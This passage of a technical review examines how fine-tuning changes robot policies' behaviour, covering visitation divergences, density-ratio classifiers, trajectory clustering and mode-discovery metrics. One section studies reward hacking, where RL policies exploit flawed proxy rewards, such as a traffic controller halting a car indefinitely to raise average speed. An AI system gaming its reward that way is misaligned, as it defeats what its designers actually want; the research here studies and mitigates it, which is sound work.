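Recording more of the past in each state can reveal some changes in the order of actions. If π0 always opens a drawer before picking up a cup and π reverses the order, a count of hand positions may show no difference, but a count that also records whether the drawer is open will show the arm holding a cup in front of a closed drawer. Researchers could also treat each complete sequence of grips as one cell, but the ten cups would then have almost ten million possible cells. With 1,000 base rollouts on record, over 99.9% of further rollouts from π0 itself would count as new.

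## How far has the pattern of visited states moved? Divergence between visitation distributions

A coverage count records which cells a policy visits but not how often, so it misses the change in the arm that grips all ten cups from above. Comparing frequencies reveals the change, since the total variation distance between the two policies' choices of grip is 0.8. Researchers can make the same comparison over all the states and actions the policies visit.

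### Measuring the distance between two patterns of visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the discounted visitation distribution of π as

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. We can picture this as stopping a rollout with probability 1 − γ at each step and noting what the robot is doing when it stops. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight. Leaving out the action gives the distribution over states alone, d_π(s).

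KL divergence and total variation apply to these distributions as they do to any others. A third measure, the chi-squared divergence, is

χ²(π||π0) = Σ [d_π(s, a) − d_π0(s, a)]² / d_π0(s, a),

which equals the average of d_π/d_π0 − 1 over π's visits. It grows very quickly when π often goes where π0 seldom went. The table compares two changes. In one, π visits a spot that π0 almost never visited. In the other, π only changes how it divides its time between two places that π0 visited equally often.

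| Change in visits | Total variation | KL(π\|\|π0) | KL(π0\|\|π) | χ²(π\|\|π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare spot goes from one visit in a million to 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 25 |
| Two common places go from 50:50 to 75:25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The second change is 50 times as large as the first by total variation, but only one hundredth as large by chi-squared.

Chi-squared seems to detect new behaviour better, but it depends on how often π0 visits rare states, which researchers can seldom measure. A record of 1,000 base rollouts of 100 steps each contains 100,000 visits, so it would probably contain none to a spot that π0 visits once in a million steps. The record would probably look the same if the true rate were one in a billion, which would raise chi-squared from 25 to about 25,000, or zero, which would make it infinite.

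The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it does not use ratios. It is the least total movement needed to turn one pattern of visits into the other, where each movement counts as the share of visits moved multiplied by the distance, or by the distance squared. If π moves half its visits to a shelf 10 cm away, the unsquared version gives 5 cm. If the shelf is a metre away, it gives 50 cm, while the KL divergence is the same in both cases. The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) explains that researchers usually calculate the distance from two sets of samples. The exact calculation is slow for large sets, so they often use a faster approximation, the Sinkhorn divergence. Like a nearest-neighbour distance, the result depends on how researchers weight the features.

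### A door that the robot seldom used

Fine-tuning methods usually measure or limit changes in a policy's actions, because the network outputs action probabilities and nobody has to estimate visits. The two kinds of change are related. In the log-likelihood ratio of a rollout, log P_π(τ) − log P_π0(τ), the probabilities of the starting state and of the environment's responses cancel, and only the action probabilities remain. Averaging over π's rollouts gives

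KL(P_π||P_π0) = E_π Σ KL(π(·|s_t) || π0(·|s_t)).

The divergence between whole trajectories is thus the expected sum of the divergences at each step, taken over the states that π visits.

Suppose a robot works in a room with a door to a second room. At each step, π0 goes through the door with probability 0.001 and π does so with probability 0.02. The policies are otherwise identical, and neither ever comes back. While the robot is in the first room, the divergence per step is

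0.02 ln(0.02/0.001) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.999) ≈ 0.041 nats,

which looks negligible. But the share of 100-step rollouts that end in the second room rises from 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. π spends an average of 43 steps in the first room, so the trajectory KL is 43 × 0.041, or about 1.8 nats.

| Measure | Choice of action in the first room | States visited, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
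| Total variation | 0.019 | 0.57 |
| KL(π\|\|π0) | 0.041 | 0.99 |
| KL(π0\|\|π) | 0.016 | 0.73 |
| χ²(π\|\|π0) | 0.36 | 4.0 |

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the total variation between two policies' state visitation distributions is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation between their action distributions. The factor arises because a different action at one step can, at worst, change every later visit, and the later steps together carry γ/(1 − γ) times the weight of the current one.

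At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so an average difference in actions of little more than 0.01 pushes the limit above 1. Total variation can never exceed 1, so a limit above 1 is uninformative. In the door example, averaging over π0's visits, 91% of which are in the first room, gives a limit of 1.7. Averaging over π's visits is equally valid and gives 0.63, close to the true value of 0.57. But that requires rollouts of π, and researchers who have those can compare the visits directly.

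Similarly, the KL divergence between state-action visits is at most the expected sum of the per-step KLs, with step t weighted by γ^t. In the door example, this sum is 1.4 and the true divergence is about 1.0. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two are equal in a deterministic environment where only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation fits this description if the state is all the text so far. A robot can usually reach the same place in several ways, and the visitation distribution merges them, which hides some of the difference between the policies.

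Merging can make the divergence between visitation distributions far smaller than the trajectory KL. Suppose an arm has a spare joint, so at each of 100 steps it can move its hand to the same point using either of two joint movements. π0 chooses between them at random and π always makes the first. Each step contributes ln 2, so the trajectory KL is about 69 nats, nearly 40 times the figure for the door. But the hand follows the same path under both policies, so the divergence between their visits to hand positions is zero.

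Two policies may have similar distributions of hand positions but very different distributions of joint angles, so a divergence of zero over hand positions doesn't guarantee that the policies act alike. If the divergence is computed over complete states and actions, zero means that the policies have the same action probabilities in every state they visit, because dividing d_π(s, a) by d_π(s) gives π's action probabilities.

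A comparison of actions at fixed states has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out how often each policy reaches those states. In RoboFFT, Li, Hu and colleagues compare a policy before and after fine-tuning at up to 512 states saved during training. They draw 64 noise vectors for each state and feed the same ones to both networks, so any differences in the actions come from the networks and not from the noise. This shows clearly how the network has changed. But at a state in the first room, 64 draws would on average include 0.06 trips through the door by π0 and 1.3 by π. A plot of those actions would barely show that most of π's runs now end somewhere else.

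### Training a classifier to tell the policies apart

With continuous states, researchers can't simply count visits, so they often train a classifier to tell π's visits from π0's. It outputs a number c(s, a) for each visit, and training minimises

E_π[log(1 + e^(−c))] + E_π0[log(1 + e^c)].

The best possible output is c(s, a) = log [d_π(s, a)/d_π0(s, a)]. To see why, suppose one kind of visit makes up 3% of π's visits and 1% of π0's. In a pool with equal numbers of visits from each policy, the odds that such a visit came from π are three to one, and the logarithm of those odds is the log-ratio of the two shares.

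The average of c over π's visits then estimates KL(π||π0), and the average of e^c − 1 estimates the chi-squared divergence. For a discounted distribution, researchers must also weight or sample the visits at step t in proportion to γ^t.

Accuracy is a more robust measure. With equal numbers of visits from each policy, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation. In the door example, a classifier that attributes every visit in the second room to π and every other visit to π0 is right 79% of the time, which corresponds to a total variation of 0.57. Apart from sampling error, a poor classifier can only make the policies look closer than they are. The classifier should be tested on rollouts it has not seen, because neighbouring steps look alike and it could otherwise score well by recognising individual runs. As a check, a second classifier trained to distinguish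 two batches of π0's own rollouts should be about 50% accurate on unseen rollouts.

Estimates of the ratio itself are less reliable, especially when the states the policies visit barely overlap. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1, centred on m and −m. The true log-ratio at x is 2mx. At m = 4, the KL divergence is 32 nats, and if we draw 1,000 samples from each distribution, there is about a 94% chance that all those from the first are positive and all those from the second are negative. If they are, a classifier can always reduce its training loss by making its output steeper, so the estimated ratio grows without limit while the true ratio stays finite.

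Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this kind of failure the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. The classifier was then almost perfectly accurate but estimated the ratio poorly. In one test, an exponential increase in samples reduced the error only linearly. To fix this, they create a chain of intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiply the results. For a fine-tuned policy, rollouts from checkpoints saved during training might serve as the intermediate datasets.

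Histograms of the estimated log-ratios can quickly show when two sets of samples have little in common. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting one for each set, because the values explode when the overlap is small. For a behaviour policy, an exploding estimate is good evidence that the policies visit different states, though the size of the estimate means little.

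In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that their classifier's output agreed well with the exact log-ratio for each blood glucose level. However, they had to limit the classifier's influence on training because its output sometimes became extremely large, and they discarded the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating chi-squared. Trimming makes sense for keeping training stable, but in a measurement it could discard the behaviour that researchers are looking for. The rare spot in the first table accounts for practically all of the chi-squared divergence of 25 but only 0.5% of π's visits, so trimming 1% would remove it.

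### Penalising changes in visits instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the proxy reward its designers specified but does worse on the true reward, which reflects what they care about. They argue that designers choose a proxy that correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour, and that training then takes the policy to states where that correlation no longer holds. They therefore tested whether penalising divergence from the states the base policy visits works better than the usual penalty on divergence from its actions.

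They used four control tasks:

- In traffic control, some of the cars merging onto a motorway are under the policy's control. The proxy is average speed and the true reward reflects commuting time.
- In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In glucose monitoring, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy emphasises the cost of the insulin and the true reward measures the risk to health.
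- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

In the first three tasks, training started from a base policy cloned from existing controllers or strategies, so it was fine-tuning in the usual sense. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs at the best penalty weight, using chi-squared divergence and counting visits to state-action pairs.

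| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits did better in every task, and the order was the same with KL divergence. The gap was widest for glucose. Laidlaw and colleagues plot an example in which a policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy, so its actions look much the same. But the small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions strong enough to prevent this would leave the policy little room to improve.

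They also prove that for almost any penalty on action divergence, there is an environment in which some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. The construction resembles the door example. The base policy leaves a good state for a bad one with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the other policy does so with twice that probability. At γ = 0.99, the per-step KL is only 0.004 nats, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two thirds. As γ approaches 1, the per-step divergence shrinks towards zero, but the shift in visits remains.

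They show that a high enough proxy reward, after a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence between the visitation distributions, guarantees an improvement in the true reward, provided that π never visits a state-action pair that π0 never visits. If π does visit such a pair, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

The experiments are good evidence that changes in visits track harmful changes in behaviour better than changes in actions do, but weaker evidence for any one way of counting visits. When the chi-squared penalty applied to states alone, the traffic result was −2.18, worse than with the penalty on actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which designers would not normally know.

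The unpenalised traffic policy is relevant to the dispute about new behaviour. It learned to stop a car on the slip road indefinitely, which kept the motorway moving fast but trapped everyone behind that car. Human drivers rarely do this, and Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as very unlikely under the base policy. But stopping briefly is ordinary driving, so the new strategy may be a familiar action repeated without end.

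Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in a follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, that policies trained with the visitation penalty still entered some regions that the base policy rarely or never visited. They traced this to the classifier, which received too few updates in each round to estimate the ratio well. Training it longer substantially reduced the visits to unseen pairs. They found no unseen pairs in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they caution that the classifier may have missed rare events. Their theoretical limit on the classifier's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data.

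### When no penalty weight favours the wanted policy

The visitation penalty works only if the wanted behaviour is close enough to the base policy's. In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often this holds in four gridworlds. For each one they trained three policies. The frozen policy learned in a safe version of the environment and then stopped learning, the hacking policy went on to learn from the flawed reward, and the oracle learned from the true one. They scored each policy as

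F(π) = J(π) − λ D(π||frozen),

where J is the return under the flawed reward, D is a visitation divergence and λ is the weight of the penalty. They then asked whether any positive λ ranks the oracle above both of the others.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the frozen, oracle and hacking policies earn observed returns of 10, 14 and 30, and that the oracle is at distance 1 from the frozen policy. The oracle beats the frozen policy only if the weight λ is below 4. If the hacking policy is at distance 3, the oracle beats it only if 14 − λ exceeds 30 − 3λ, which requires λ above 8, so no weight satisfies both conditions. If the hacking policy were at distance 6, any λ between 3.2 and 4 would work.

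Opryshko and colleagues estimated the visits from 1,000 rollouts and repeated the test for ten training runs. They used two kinds of random policy. Softmax policies sample each action according to its estimated value, while ε-greedy policies take a random action with 5% probability and the best action otherwise. The table shows how many of the ten runs had a suitable weight.

| Gridworld | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | ε-greedy, √χ² | ε-greedy, KL |
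|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Absent Supervisor | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Tomato Watering | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A suitable weight existed in only 42 of the 160 cases, and never in Rocks and Diamonds. A switch in that environment raises the observed reward for each rock from −1 to +10, while a diamond earns 1, so a penalty may have to be very strong to cancel the gain from cheating.

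The test ranks only three fixed policies, whereas training with the penalty could find a fourth that scores higher than any of them. The results also depend heavily on how the policies were made random. Changing the method raised the number of suitable runs from zero to four or six in Box Moving and lowered it in Absent Supervisor, although the underlying value estimates were the same.

The test is also consistent with the results of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalty worked well in their own tomato gridworld. Their base policy there was trained on the true reward and then given a 10% chance of taking a random action, so the wanted policy was probably close to it. The frozen policies of Opryshko and colleagues were trained in a different version of the environment, and the oracle may have had to move much further from them.

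### A large distance need not mean a new mode

The robot with the door moved a long way by any of these measures, but it did not gain a mode at a threshold of 5%. π0 already ended about 10% of its runs in the second room, so the mode-selection claim holds. A policy can also gain a mode while moving very little, as the cup-clearing arm did when it gained a grip from above but was only 0.05 from π0 in total variation. The direction of a KL divergence determines whether it is more sensitive to gains or losses. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses KL(π0||π) to stop language models from losing solutions.

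Wasserstein distance can also be the same for different changes in behaviour. The plain distance is 1 mm whether an arm puts 1% of its cups on a shelf 10 cm from the usual place or puts every cup 1 mm to the right. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) therefore supplements this distance with a test of whether a given number of samples from a policy reaches each of the demonstrator's modes.

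A single divergence value therefore doesn't show whether π lost a behaviour, gained one or made a rare one common, or whether anybody wanted the change. Researchers can recover some of this information if they keep the log-ratio for each visit as well as the average. They can then find the visits with the highest log-ratios and watch those parts of the rollouts. In the door example, they would see the robot in the second room, and a search of π0's rollouts would show that the robot had also been there before fine-tuning.

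## Is it a new strategy? Clustering of trajectories

A log-ratio can show that a robot now spends more time in the second room, but someone still has to decide whether going there is a new strategy. Clustering makes that decision explicit by sorting whole rollouts of both policies into strategies.

### Grouping the rollouts of both policies

The researchers run both policies equally often from the same starting scenes and describe each rollout by features such as the path of the hand or the point where the gripper first touches the cup. An algorithm groups all the rollouts by similarity, without using the policy labels, and the researchers count each policy's rollouts in every group. Fine-tuning may have added a strategy if a group contains only rollouts of π, or removed one if a group contains only rollouts of π0.

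Small groups can come entirely from one policy by chance. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, a group of five would contain only rollouts of π about once in 32, so we would expect about one such group among 40. As with coverage scores, we can measure this effect by replacing π's rollouts with a second batch from π0. Even a large group containing only π's rollouts doesn't prove that the strategy is new, because 1,000 base rollouts can miss a strategy that π0 uses in up to about 0.3% of runs.

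Rollouts also differ in speed, so a step-by-step comparison could put a slow grasp and a fast one in different clusters. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a global alignment kernel. It adds up the similarity of two rollouts over every way of matching their steps in order, so a pause in one has little effect on the result.

*Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups trajectories by the policy that probably generated them rather than by their shape. This suits a dataset that mixes several controllers, but it would be a poor test of whether a strategy is new, because it might separate π from π0 merely because π grips 2 mm lower every time.

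### Features and the number of groups

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) groups parts of rollouts to help engineers understand how a robot fails. The method cuts each rollout into short windows, averages the policy's internal features over each window, compresses the result and sorts the windows into K behaviours. A rollout then becomes a sequence such as reach, grasp and lift. The graph has a node for each behaviour and an arrow for each observed transition.

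Such a graph can miss a new strategy made of old parts. Suppose π0's rollouts follow either A–B–C or D–B–E, and π learns A–B–E. The graph gains no nodes or arrows, because A–B and B–E were already there. Bauer and colleagues also offer a tree that separates different histories, so A–B–E would appear as a new branch. By default, the tree hides branches that account for less than 2% of rollouts, so rare strategies may not appear unless the user turns that setting off.

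Bauer and colleagues compared features by checking how well the resulting groups matched the moments when the gripper opened or closed in three real tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy's own features averaged 0.23, readings of the robot's position and joints averaged 0.13, and features from a general-purpose image network averaged 0.11. But with the compression method they normally use, the policy's own features scored lowest, at 0.16, compared with 0.18 for the robot readings and 0.17 for the image network.

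The policy's features can also change during fine-tuning. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in language models. It groups the base model's answers by the model's internal representations, then keeps those groups fixed throughout reinforcement learning. This shows how often the model uses each old strategy. To find new strategies, researchers should freeze only the features and regroup the pooled rollouts.

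The number of groups matters just as much. Suppose 1,000 rollouts pass an obstacle, half on its left and half on its right. The two routes are 20 cm apart, and the rollouts on each vary sideways with a standard deviation of 3 cm but hardly at all in height. Another 20 rollouts, all from π, take the left-hand route 10 cm higher. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances between the rollouts and the centres of their groups. With two groups, it separates left from right. With four, it splits each route into two halves, because this reduces the sum more than giving the high rollouts their own group. The high rollouts get their own group only when there are five.

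*ORCAID* (2026) groups visited states using the elbow method, which stops adding groups once the total no longer falls sharply. In this example, the method would stop at two groups and miss the high route. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and needs no preset number of groups. It can leave isolated rollouts ungrouped, so researchers should also watch those in case π has a new strategy that it seldom uses.

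Other methods merge trajectories until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. *Learning from the Test* (2026), which looks for faults in trained agents, counted behavioural patterns at three thresholds. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the average count fell from 100 to 4 for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but only from 4.2 to 3.0 for MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill. A claim about new strategies in CartPole would depend heavily on the threshold.

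### Labelling the groups and checking that they are stable

Many studies skip clustering and label rollouts with a hand-written rule. In the Avoiding task from D3IL, a benchmark of robot demonstrations, a robot must reach a finish line without touching any of six obstacles. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) lists 24 successful paths, with four demonstrations of each. A rule can label thousands of rollouts consistently, but it captures only the distinctions its author thought of.

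People watching videos of rollouts can notice a strategy that nobody listed, such as pushing a can instead of grasping it. They should not know which policy they are watching, because someone who expects fine-tuning to produce new behaviour may be quicker to see it in π's rollouts. If two people label the same rollouts separately, their disagreements show which distinctions are unclear.

Vision-language models can do some of this work. Bauer and colleagues give one a grid of images from each group, prompt it for a caption, and then have it check the captions against one another. The groups are fixed before captioning, so a good caption can't correct a bad grouping. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) lets a model change the groups, using a prompt to split a group if a user's preference would treat two parts of it differently.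 The same rollouts could then form one strategy for a user who cares only about speed and two for a user who wants the arm to stay away from a vase.

Researchers can test whether the groups are stable by repeating the grouping with different random seeds, samples of rollouts and numbers of groups. The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by checking which pairs of rollouts each puts together. It is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Longhini and colleagues used it to compare three training runs of a method that assigns numbered codes to the behaviours of a simulated four-legged robot. The first two runs scored 1.00 against each other and 0.74 against the third, in which two codes led to the same goal. The first two runs produced identical groups but gave every group a different code, so researchers should compare the groups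 and not their numbers.

Cui and colleagues also checked behaviour by trying to elicit each of seven candidate strategies with examples or instructions. They kept the five for which this reliably moved the model's answers towards the matching group. This helps test whether a group reflects a strategy the model can use on request or is only a pattern in the features.

### How Behavioral Mode Discovery measures variety

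Longhini and colleagues' Behavioral Mode Discovery measures how many modes a policy has and tries to preserve them during fine-tuning. For evaluation, a heuristic assigns each of 1,024 simulated rollouts to a known mode. The researchers then report four figures:

- The success rate is the share of all rollouts that complete the task.
- Success per mode is the success rate within each mode, averaged over all the modes. A policy that always takes one of 24 routes and always succeeds has a success rate of 100% but averages only 4% per mode.
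- Mode coverage is the share of modes in which the policy succeeds at least 80% of the time.
- Mode entropy is H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of rollouts in mode i. The reported values run from 0, when every rollout is in one mode, to 1, when all the modes are equally common.

Mode coverage and entropy can give different results. If a policy uses a mode once in 1,024 rollouts and succeeds, that mode counts as solved but adds almost nothing to the entropy.

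High entropy can also mislead. *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (2024), which introduced the D3IL benchmark, points out that a policy can score highly by behaving differently from different starting states, even if it always does the same thing from each one. The paper therefore adds a conditional entropy, which measures variety from the same starting state. This measure would help with a case like the game agent of Jelley and colleagues, which used all three pads but seldom reached the right-hand one from the right. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) suggests that random actions are another possible cause of high entropy, which may explain why a cloned policy that was poor at stacking two boxes had competitive entropy on the third.

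All these figures require a list of modes. For cases without one, Longhini and colleagues estimate the mutual information between a code z and the states s that the robot visits, which is how much a visited state reveals about the code. They draw a code at random at the start of each rollout and keep it fixed. A steering policy uses it to choose the noise for the frozen π0 at every step, and a classifier q tries to guess the code from each state. The classifier gives a lower bound:

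I(Z;S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)] ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

Here p(z|s) is the true probability of the code given the state. The two sides differ by the average of KL(p(z|s)||q(z|s)), which is never negative, so a poor classifier can only make the estimate too low. Training rewards the steering policy for making its codes easy to recognise, which pushes different codes towards different behaviours.

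Longhini and colleagues checked the estimate on policies cloned from demonstrations with one, two or four goals. They used four equally likely codes each time, so the bound is log 4 (1.39) minus the classifier's loss. The ceiling in the table is the value we would expect if the states revealed the goal perfectly and nothing else.

| Goals in the demonstrations | Classifier's loss | Estimated mutual information | Ceiling |
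|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 1.39 |

With one goal, the classifier did no better than guessing. The other two estimates rose in the right order but stayed below their maximum possible values, probably in part because all the rollouts began at the same point, where the state can't be used to tell them apart.

This is a good check for simple, well-separated modes. In harder cases the estimate could be too high, because a policy whose codes produce trajectories that consistently differ by 2 mm could score as well as one whose codes produce entirely different routes. Longhini and colleagues sometimes found two codes for one mode, and they needed eight codes to preserve all four modes on a version of this task with rotated goals.

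The estimate can also be too low if the noise doesn't control the mode. *MOSS* (2026) examined a flow policy with four routes to a goal, and found that the noise behind its first eight actions partly predicted the route. Centring the noise on its average for one route produced that route in 62% of runs, up from 20% of successful runs with ordinary noise. Much of the choice of route therefore depended on something else, such as noise drawn later in the run.

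### What fine-tuning did to the modes

Longhini and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion policy by changing its weights (DPPO), by adding small corrections to its actions (the residual method) and by steering. They then added a regulariser, an extra reward of λ[log q(z|s) − log p(z)], where λ sets its strength and q(z|s) is the probability a classifier assigns to the code z given the state s. This reward is higher when the classifier can identify the code, so the policy loses reward if all the codes lead to the same behaviour.

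The effect was largest on Avoid, their version of the obstacle task. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Policy on Avoid | Success | Modes solved, out of 24 | Entropy | Modes solved with the regulariser | Entropy with the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 94% | 20 | 0.63 | – | – |
| DPPO | 100% | 6.33 | 0.13 | 9.67 | 0.57 |
| DPPO, 10 denoising steps tuned | 100% | 1 | 0.00 | – | – |
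| Residual | 98% | 1 | 0.00 | 7.33 | 0.53 |
| Steering | 100% | 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.58 |

Every method raised the policy's success rate, but all of them lost most of its routes. Longhini and colleagues think this happened because the routes differ in length and training favoured the shorter ones. DPPO's loss is even greater when measured by entropy than by mode count. Its entropy of 0.13 is equivalent to using only about 1.5 modes equally often, so most of its 6.33 solved modes must have been rare.

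With the regulariser, entropy came close to the base policy's, but the policies still solved at most half as many modes. DPPO's success rate also fell to 94%.

On Lift, a robot stands a peg upright by gripping it from one side or the other. The base policy succeeded in only 14% of runs, but it used both sides about equally, with an entropy of 0.97. DPPO raised success to 99% but almost always used one side. The residual method did the same without the regulariser, but with it succeeded from both sides. The regulariser did not help DPPO.

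Mode coverage on Lift rose from zero to two under the regularised residual method, but neither mode was new. The base policy had already tried both and usually failed. Mode coverage can therefore rise without the policy learning a new strategy, if it gets better at something it already attempted.

How many modes a policy lost depended on the method and the task. ANYmal, the four-legged robot, can walk to any of four goals. After ordinary steering it went to only one, and two standard exploration bonuses made no difference. The residual method without the regulariser kept an average of 3.67 goals, the same as steering with the regulariser.

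### Strategies that a fixed list cannot show

Checking π against a fixed list of modes can show that it has lost a mode, but not that it has learned a strategy missing from the list. For example, if π learned to tip the peg upright without gripping it, a rule that records which side the gripper touched would label this as one of the two existing modes.

Falling entropy has the same weakness. If π0 gripped each side equally often and π always tips the peg from the red side, entropy falls from 1 to 0. Both grips have gone and the tipping is new, but entropy would fall by the same amount if fine-tuning had kept the red grip and removed only the blue one. The losses on Avoid are good evidence that fine-tuning narrowed the policy, but they don't by themselves show that the remaining routes were common, or even present, under π0.

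Researchers can detect a gain if the list includes modes that π0 never uses. In Franka Kitchen, a simulated robot succeeds by completing any three of four jobs, which gives 24 possible sequences. The base policy completed some sequences of one or two jobs but none of three. After standard fine-tuning, every method converged on the same sequence of three: kettle, burner, light switch. With the regulariser, steering found three such sequences, though one was missing in some training runs.

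The steering method completed the kettle sequence in 99% of runs without changing π0's weights. The frozen policy could therefore already produce all the necessary actions when it received suitable noise, and the gains measured in rollouts came from putting those actions together reliably.

Learned codes don't solve the problem of the fixed list. In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) sort human demonstrations into patterns, each with its own code. They train a policy to imitate each pattern on request, then improve it with reinforcement learning. This preserved several strategies where standard reinforcement learning settled on one. But the codes come from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can change what the policy does under each code, so a policy could move to a new route while keeping its old code.

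Yang and colleagues also note that a classifier trained on familiar states can't distinguish the codes in unfamiliar ones. A policy that explores new states may therefore seem to have lost variety. Longhini and colleagues found a related problem on Lift, where success fell to zero when they stopped updating the classifier and the steering policy during fine-tuning. They attribute this to the policy moving into states unlike those seen before.

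### Looking for strategies without a list

Li, Liu and colleagues compared trajectories directly, without assigning them to modes. They studied two vision-language-action models in simulation and found that reinforcement learning made the full set of rollouts, including failures, more alike but made the successful ones less alike. In one model, the success rate rose from 41% to 75%.

For that model, they also measured how well a sample of successful rollouts represents π0's own successes. For each π0 success, they found the most similar rollout in the sample, then averaged the similarities. With up to 64 successes in each sample, the average was 95.2% for the sample from π0 and 90.9% for the sample from π. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different trajectories in a set, was 3.13 for π0 and 3.36 for π, a difference that could be due to chance.

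Neither result tests for new strategies. The similarity score measures how much of π0's behaviour survives, and the Vendi score could rise only because π uses old strategies more evenly. Reversing the similarity score would be more useful. For each success of π, researchers could find the most similar success of π0, then watch the π rollouts with the poorest matches.

Novelty search uses this kind of distance to generate behaviour. It rewards a candidate for being far from its nearest neighbour among the solutions found so far, so nobody has to list the possible strategies first. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) applies novelty search to whole robot trajectories, requires each one to perform well, and then trains policies on the results. This method found almost all the routes through a maze of cylinders, where ordinary diversity training found only a few.

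A search like this could supply a better list of modes, because it looks for routes that work in the environment whether or not either policy uses them. Researchers could then check which of these routes appear in the rollouts of π0 and π. But the results depend on the features the search uses. In a second task, where a robot pushes a cube off a table, Braun and colleagues found that other methods tended to vary details such as the cube's final orientation, while their method found ways to push it in four directions.

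Language models can help choose the features. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) asks a model to pick four important moments in a task, such as the first contact with an object, and to write code that extracts information at each one. This could reveal a difference that a human-written rule leaves out. However, the model chooses the moments before the search begins, so the code may not record what makes an unexpected strategy new. For example, pushing a can and grasping it might look the same at first contact and at the end of the run, and differ only in whether the can left the table in between.

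## Tests that ask the pretrained policy for the behaviour: resampling, steering and withheld demonstrations

If a cluster contains only rollouts of π, then π0 did not produce the behaviour in the recorded runs, but it may still be able to. Researchers can test this by running π0 many more times, choosing its input noise, or retraining it without demonstrations of the behaviour.

### Running the base policy many times

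If π0 produces a behaviour in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A behaviour with a rate of 0.001 per run has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs and a 63% chance in 1,000. Not seeing it only puts an upper limit on its rate. After n runs without it, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That limit is about 14% for 20 robot trials and 0.1% for 3,000 simulated runs.

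Even 3,000 runs may be too few, because fine-tuning can involve more episodes than that. At a rate of 0.1%, a behaviour would occur about ten times in the first 10,000 episodes even if π0 never changed, and that might be enough for training to amplify it. Researchers would need about 30,000 runs of π0 without seeing the behaviour to bring the expected number below one.

The test should count pushes, meaning runs in which the can reaches the pot without leaving the table, rather than successes. The cloned policy already succeeds at the can task sometimes, so another success doesn't show whether it can push. If an automatic detector gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 runs on average, it will report at least one push in 63% of 1,000-run tests, even if π0 never pushes. Someone should therefore watch every run the detector flags.

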